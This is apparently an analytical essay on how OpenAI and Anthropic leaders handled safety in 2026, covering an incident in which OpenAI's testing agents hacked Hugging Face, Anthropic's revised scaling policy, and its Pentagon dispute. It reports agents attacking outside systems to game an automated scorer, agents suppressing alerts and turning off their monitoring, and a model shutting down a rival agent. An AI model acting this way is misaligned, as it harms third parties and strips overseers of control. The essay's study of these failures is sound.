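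Hugging Face noticed the attack first and stopped it. OpenAI's security team independently detected trouble on 19 July, but in OpenAI's own systems, where agents gained administrator access to a research cluster a few hours later. Responders connected this to the attack on Hugging Face only after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacting the company. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out.

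Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

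Some ExploitGym exercises are impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

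Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and read the agents' private reasoning, which few outsiders ever see. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text. Their assignment covered what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident, so the dates in the table and the explanation of why staff let the tests continue come from the company's own account. That account is more believable because much of it is embarrassing to OpenAI.

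One gap in OpenAI's technical safeguards was that it had not run its monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, on these tests. OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the result may partly reflect hindsight, because OpenAI had since tuned its monitoring to find this kind of behaviour.

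People had seen warning signs even without those monitors. The team that saw the agents online in May did not get the message to those who handled the crash in July, and the staff on call in June had no firm rule requiring them to stop the test. These were problems of management more than of computer security. OpenAI accepted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs, and promised clearer rules on when to raise the alarm and who may stop a test.

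It is less clear how far the incidents can be traced to Altman. Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the incident followed from choices about what to build and which safeguards to leave off, and assumed that those choices had reached Altman. OpenAI says on-call staff made the decision on 27 June. A chief executive can still influence such a decision indirectly, by determining how many people work on safety, how quickly they have to finish, and whether they expect thanks or blame for halting an expensive experiment.

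### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, a day after making the connection, and called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, for its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work. It also began to require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all training and testing where they use tools. Responders are now expected to pause whatever caused a severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

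The pause delayed OpenAI in a close race, so it is better evidence of concern than a new policy would be, but it was fairly short. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, and the company restarted it on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain. The run was part of the work on OpenAI's next major models, and the company had already judged that one of them, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's framework was supposed to specify the safeguards for such a model before one existed, but the company had not updated the framework since April 2025 and was working out the safeguards as it went.

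Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks at the end of July and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI was preparing to list on the stock market, and Altman had asked employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company disputed the report and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also left.

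In October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled sensitive information. It did not link the dismissals to the incident or to METR. Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company, said OpenAI told him in person that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Jasmine Wang, another of the three, said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, which she said the company had allowed her to do for recruiting.

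OpenAI never published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. A company has to be able to act when staff mishandle secrets, particularly secrets about hacking. But the three former employees warned in a joint letter that colleagues had become afraid to speak up. That is a serious problem whether or not OpenAI was right, because only employees could report warning signs like those in May and June.

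David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left around the same time and criticised the company in The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he thought OpenAI fixed safety problems only after they appeared and should learn from aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in several layers of protection beforehand. He said the same of other AI laboratories, so his criticism is only partly about OpenAI's leaders.

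OpenAI continued to disclose problems. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and turned off some of their monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Few companies would volunteer such findings shortly before a stock market listing, although a state investigation was already under way and regulators might have found out anyway.

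### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the foundation as defendants. A year earlier, he had negotiated to keep the foundation in control.

The state's central allegation is that the break-in was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public by claiming its tests were secure and closely watched. The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on a foreign government's health database. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than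 80 times during testing, then refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct at issue, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognising when agents act against instructions.

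No court has ruled on the allegations, and some are much better supported than others. OpenAI has conceded that it missed early signs, but this does not show that it knew its safeguards were inadequate. Its staff might have misjudged them. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control, because it could include anything from a blocked attempt to reach a website to an incident like the Hugging Face one.

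Pusateri has a point about other developers, since agents from Anthropic and Meta have also entered outside systems without permission. But his reply doesn't address the complaint about OpenAI's own decision to restart testing two days after discovering that someone had seized control of a server.

The claim about culture will be the hardest to prove, because it is easier to show that OpenAI's precautions fell behind its models than that a wish for growth was the reason. Leike made a similar claim in 2024, and what happened to his team's computing power supports him. The break-in is more ambiguous evidence, because it happened during a safety test, which a company indifferent to safety might not have run.

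### Whether the committee used its powers

Kolter gave the best evidence of the committee at work when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had held up others. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying nobody had pushed back. The committee therefore has some influence over releases, although outsiders do not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

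The committee's part in the Hugging Face incident is much harder to establish. The advocates could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had a say in restarting the tests. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. The company described the training pause as its own decision, without saying whether the committee had asked for it. The advocates' September review also mentions no case of the foundation removing a company director.

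The committee's best-known power, stopping OpenAI from releasing a model, would not have helped in any case, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal experiment that nobody meant to release. The committee would have needed to use its broader authority over how the company develops models, and to do that it had to know what was happening in the tests. Kolter is entitled to whatever safety information the company's directors receive, but in early July even the leaders handling the crash did not know that the agents had been talking to one another.

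## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it dropped it

Anthropic is a better test than OpenAI of how much a leader's stated priority affects what a company does, because Dario Amodei and his co-founders said they feared the technology before they started the company, and they have led it ever since. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026.

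### The 2023 policy and its escape clause

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework and the first of its kind from any AI company. The policy set capability thresholds, which were dangerous things a future model might be able to do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. For each one, Anthropic listed the safeguards it would need if a model reached that threshold. Some were to stop customers from misusing the model, and others were to stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions.

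Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, intending to fill them in as it learned more. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait. In the 2023 text, it wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", a line the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

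The rules had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that its newest models were of little use to someone trying to make a weapon, so it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. But in the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that they added little to the risk at that level.

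The policy also had an escape clause, which Anthropic later widened. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

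The 2023 exception was for a disaster, but the 2024 one could apply in an ordinary race against a less careful competitor. So for its last 16 months, the promise to pause depended partly on how rivals behaved.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the main terms with those of the earlier policy.

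| Subject | Before February 2026 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it lacks the required safeguards, unless it uses the escape clause | Anthropic delays its most capable models if it has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse | ASL-3, from May 2025 | Anthropic keeps them, whatever competitors do |
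| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own obligation for later models | A recommendation to the industry |
| Models that greatly speed up AI research | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Anthropic must pursue a list of safety goals, and the industry should make a "strong argument" that the risks are low |

The remaining commitments to delay cover the two easiest situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it has time to wait, and if every close competitor is careful, it loses little by being equally careful. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop in the hard case, a close race against a less careful competitor. A revision in April added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this does not oblige it to pause.

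Anthropic meant two new kinds of document to make up for dropping the promise. One is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models every three to six months and explains why it is going ahead. The reports cover publicly released models and some that only staff use. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, approve them. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by citing the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

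The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of nonbinding goals, such as keeping central records of all important development work and searching them for misconduct by people or AI. Anthropic grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, although one was only to launch some security research projects and the other was to complete an internal report (Anthropic, 2026). It then set more detailed goals for the projects.

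### Why Anthropic said it changed course

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training models, and that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that dropping the promise was a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, but came to think that the promise to pause had been a design mistake. He argued that nobody could foresee well enough which safeguards a future model would need, so a rigid promise might force the company to take burdensome and useless measures. The higher safety levels seemed to require protecting model weights against the best state-backed hackers. RAND, an American research institute, considers this impossible at present without government help, and Karnofsky thought Anthropic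 could manage it only by halting development for years or slowing it just as much.

Karnofsky also argued that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might shut the company down, everyone involved had a reason to find that it hadn't. He said he had felt this pressure, though he did not think Anthropic had reached any unreasonable conclusions because of it.

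Events that month show what he meant. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do all the work of a junior researcher, which was one of the old policy's thresholds. It added that ruling out this ability was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. Staff had been discussing a similar policy since early 2025, so Anthropic didn't invent the change to suit that model, though a critic could say it removed the threshold just as it was about to cross it.

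Anthropic gave two further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm other companies and governments into acting, but the test results were too ambiguous to do that. The US government had meanwhile become more interested in growth and competitiveness than in safety.

### The race argument and when it fails

Kaplan's explanation is a form of the race argument. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a formal model that helps to show what this argument depends on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at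 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the stronger one is ahead by d. If the leader chooses caution s, which is the chance that its AI is safe, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own caution to just under s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e measures how much a team minds losing. The follower therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than d/e, so this is the most caution the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader's AI is safe 40% of the time. If the teams regard losing as no better than a disaster, e is 1 and the figure falls to 20%.

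A bigger lead allows more caution, which is a reason to keep a careful company in front. But Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, which is a reason for a careful company to stay out of the race. Their model doesn't include a team that is careful on principle, as Anthropic's argument requires Anthropic to be.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, includes that difference. Suppose a careful developer would run a 10% risk of a catastrophic accident if it led the race, and its rival a 20% risk. If the careful developer pauses, the rival leads and the risk is 20%. If it continues and has a 50% chance of leading, the average risk is 15%, so continuing is safer even though it means building something dangerous.

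Now suppose that the careful developer's presence makes everyone hurry, adding six percentage points to both risks. The careful developer's risk becomes 16% and the rival's 26%, for an average of 21%, so pausing is now safer, at 20%. Pausing becomes safer once hurrying adds more than five points, which is the careful developer's chance of leading (one half) multiplied by the difference between the two risks (ten points).

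Nobody has measured the real figures, and it isn't clear whether Anthropic's presence raises or lowers the risk from other companies. Anthropic sells some of the most capable models, which gives competitors a reason to hurry. But 11 companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published its own, and some have copied its defences against biological weapons.

The example also assumes that the rival behaves the same way whether or not the careful developer pauses. If a pause shocked governments into passing rules that cut the rival's risk from 20% to 14%, pausing would be safer than continuing at 15%. Karnofsky thought that under current politics, a pause would instead make Anthropic look alarmist, and some competitors would treat it as an opportunity.

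My main reservation about the argument is that the company makes the calculation itself. If it wants to continue, it has a strong incentive to believe that it is much safer than its rivals and that its presence does little to speed them up.

### The case against the change

Most of the critics Mowshowitz quotes objected that Anthropic had benefited from a promise it was not prepared to keep. They did not want it to pause merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. In one online discussion, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had scolded a sceptic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger later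 said he had meant only that the policy stated them clearly, not that they could never change.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said Anthropic had benefited from the commitments, which its staff had used to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. The last use would be the most serious, because a law could have bound Anthropic's competitors as well.

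Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the new policy, disputed that point. He said the company had hoped its voluntary rules would become law once they had proved workable. But he conceded that much of the original text, and many employees' remarks in 2023 and 2024, had made the promises sound far more binding than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism.

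This concession matters more than whether the escape clause technically allowed the change, because people took jobs and gave political support based on what they heard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, said he had never believed in the policy and asked others to notice how often such cynicism proves right.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME that a threshold for halting development forces a company to notice how much the danger has grown. He worried that without one, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

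Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought it had three options: stop and fall behind, keep the promise in place and use the escape clause when the time came, or admit that it would not stop. They preferred the admission. They also valued the Risk Reports because no other developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

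They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more that was within its power, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models. And they argued that if Anthropic believed only regulation could solve the problem, it should have been campaigning harder for regulation. I find this their most telling criticism, because it applies even if Anthropic's reasoning is right.

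### How the new policy has worked

Anthropic had already piloted a Risk Report in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR reviewed that report and has reviewed several since.

In May 2026, an outside review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first full Risk Report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the dangers of AI models doing AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic had volunteered for the review, which its policy did not yet require.

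The second full report, in August, raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」*, the evidence included a test in which several agents competed in a shared workspace and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model shut down one of its rivals. METR, which reviewed this part of the report in October, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The models' limited capability is weak reassurance, since Anthropic is working to increase it.

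METR's November findings were more troubling. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, although it considered that figure very uncertain. It also warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement because it measured tasks that are easy to check.

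METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold and that the August report had understated the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had offered openness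 as a substitute for the pause, and competition was now limiting that openness too.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), expecting AI to double progress is enough to meet the threshold. The company had redefined the threshold in April and July, which made it hard for outsiders to follow how close the models were to it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from her colleagues' findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

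The announcement supports Karnofsky's view of incentives. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a possible shutdown, Anthropic was willing to declare the crossing early, from a forecast. Version 3.0's threshold was based on the old policy's highest one for AI research. Under that policy, crossing it without adequate safeguards would have required Anthropic to pause or use the escape clause. Now Anthropic has to pursue its Roadmap goals and obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, but it can keep training models while it does so.

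Nobody can be certain that the old policy would have stopped Anthropic in November, because the company never fully defined the safeguards it would have needed. But it dropped the promise less than nine months before it would have had to decide whether to pause.

### What the promise was worth

Anthropic's other conduct fits badly with the simplest explanation for the reversal, that Amodei stopped caring about safety. The company kept its existing safeguards, let METR examine its internal data and published unwelcome conclusions while preparing to sell shares. In September, Amodei also called for the whole industry to slow down. An insincere leader could have kept the old promise on paper and relied on the escape clause later, with much less damage to his reputation.

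Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it dropped the promise, so falling behind does not explain the decision. A company in front has more room for caution than a follower, but it also has more to lose by stopping, and its leaders can more easily believe that the world is safer with them ahead. The race argument therefore appeals most to people who fear the technology, since a purely commercial executive doesn't need it to keep going.

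Anthropic's structure did little to prevent the change. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. No customer, regulator or member of the public could have forced Anthropic to keep the old terms. In late April, the trust gained the right to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This helps it find out what is happening but does not let it order a pause.

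Anthropic kept the commitments it could meet while staying in the race and dropped its promise to pause, which might have forced it out of the race. Amodei's concern for safety probably led the company to keep more commitments than it would have under another leader. But a promise to pause comes due when pausing would hurt the company most, and a leader who sincerely believes that his company makes the race safer will then have a moral reason to break it as well as a financial one. Such a promise needs an enforcer outside the company, preferably one that can also stop its competitors.

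## Anthropic's costly choices: a delayed product, a lost Pentagon contract and a withheld model

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise cost it any money. But three other decisions did cost it money, or risked doing so. In 2022 it held back a chatbot that was ready before ChatGPT. In February 2026, the month it rewrote its safety policy, it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its military contracts. In April it withheld a model with unusual hacking abilities from general release. Rivals faced similar choices, so these decisions help show whether a safety-focused leader behaves differently when safety costs money.

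### Holding back Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, reports that Amodei chose further safety testing because he feared starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

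Amodei has since called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI because of it, NDTV reported. Perrigo thought it had probably cost the company billions of dollars. His estimate is hard to verify, because a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve as many users as ChatGPT attracted. Amodei couldn't have known how much he was giving up, since no chatbot had yet prompted a rush of investment. The delay shows he would forgo some money and fame for safety, but not that he would knowingly forgo billions.

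Amodei thinks the world probably gained a few months in return. Anthropic also gained credibility, because many people in AI safety took the decision as a sign that it put safety ahead of money. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected he had been right but said it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other even though both would do better by cooperating.

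He has also called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that Anthropic briefly had a powerful model the public had not seen. Once OpenAI had started the race, he felt free to join it. The commitments to delay that remain in Anthropic's 2026 safety policy likewise depend on what its competitors do.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had worked hard to win the Pentagon as a customer before their dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations,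 but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other federal agencies. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

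Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to surveillance partly because the law allowed too much of it. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that permitted every lawful use would therefore permit some of the surveillance he feared. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough for them, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help improve reliability.

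On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, as the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted in an April order.

The $200 million agreement was the smaller part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The company told the California court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the restrictions stood. More than 100 business customers had contacted it to express concern, and one partner had switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The revenue figure is Anthropic's own estimate, made in a lawsuit where larger losses helped its case. But if Hegseth had enforced his order literally, it would have threatened much more than government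 sales, because Amazon and Google, which had both invested in Anthropic, also supply the Pentagon.

### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Claude had been the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. Anthropic lost that advantage before the deadline, when xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok model, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February. OpenAI reached an agreement on 27 February. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and xAI's owner, SpaceX. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had disclosed no meaningful information about the limits in the agreements.

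OpenAI denied that it had given way. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed the same two forbidden uses as Anthropic and added a third, high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI planned to enforce these limits by running its models only in the cloud, where its software could screen requests and its staff could monitor the work. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so OpenAI may have been better able to detect violations.

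But OpenAI's written terms were looser. The contract permitted "all lawful purposes" and prohibited AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's claims about surveillance appeared misleading at best. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on monitoring Americans, including with purchased personal data. This addressed the example Amodei had used, but the ban covers only intentional surveillance.

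OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. In an internal memo that leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he apologised for the memo's tone a few days later. Altman and Amodei said they wanted similar limits, but Altman accepted wording that depended heavily on existing law, while Amodei risked Anthropic's government business by refusing it.

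### Two court cases with different results

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. A federal district court in San Francisco considered the wider government ban and the designation under a military procurement law, Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit considered the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

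| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Blocks the wider ban and the Section 3252 designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | Washington | Leaves the Supply Chain Security Act designation in force while the case continues |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Rules that the wider ban and the Section 3252 designation were unlawful |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the Supply Chain Security Act designation by two votes to one |

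In April, the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They still refused to intervene in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, calling the danger to Anthropic "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

In August, Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's behaviour also suggested that it didn't fear sabotage. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. The day after he signed the designation, his under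 secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these wider penalties.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result partly because the law it applied was broader. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges also disagreed with Lin about the facts, finding that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor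 that enforced restrictions the government disliked.

Neither court found that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. The Washington majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That makes the ruling more discouraging for other suppliers, because a company that limits its product for sincere safety reasons can still lose its Pentagon business, and contractors can be barred from using the product in Pentagon work.

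On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude across the federal government.

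### Military work and the strike on Minab

Anthropic's refusal was narrow, and the company never tried to leave military work altogether. After the designation, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered the Pentagon its models at nominal cost during the transition so that troops would not lose important tools during major combat. He wrote that Anthropic and the department had much more in common than they had differences. The Pentagon used the company's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

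One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He said a human makes the final decision.

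His uncertainty is believable, because Anthropic can't see the military's requests to Claude. It is also troubling, because the company had agreed to provide a model for deadly work without being able to learn how the military used it, so it couldn't tell whether Claude had played a part in the deaths.

If a person approved the target, the strike also fell outside both uses Anthropic had refused. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not stop an officer from trusting a faulty recommendation. Amodei accepted a serious loss to keep his two limits, but they did not address much of the danger of military AI.

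### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying that it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The government then forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

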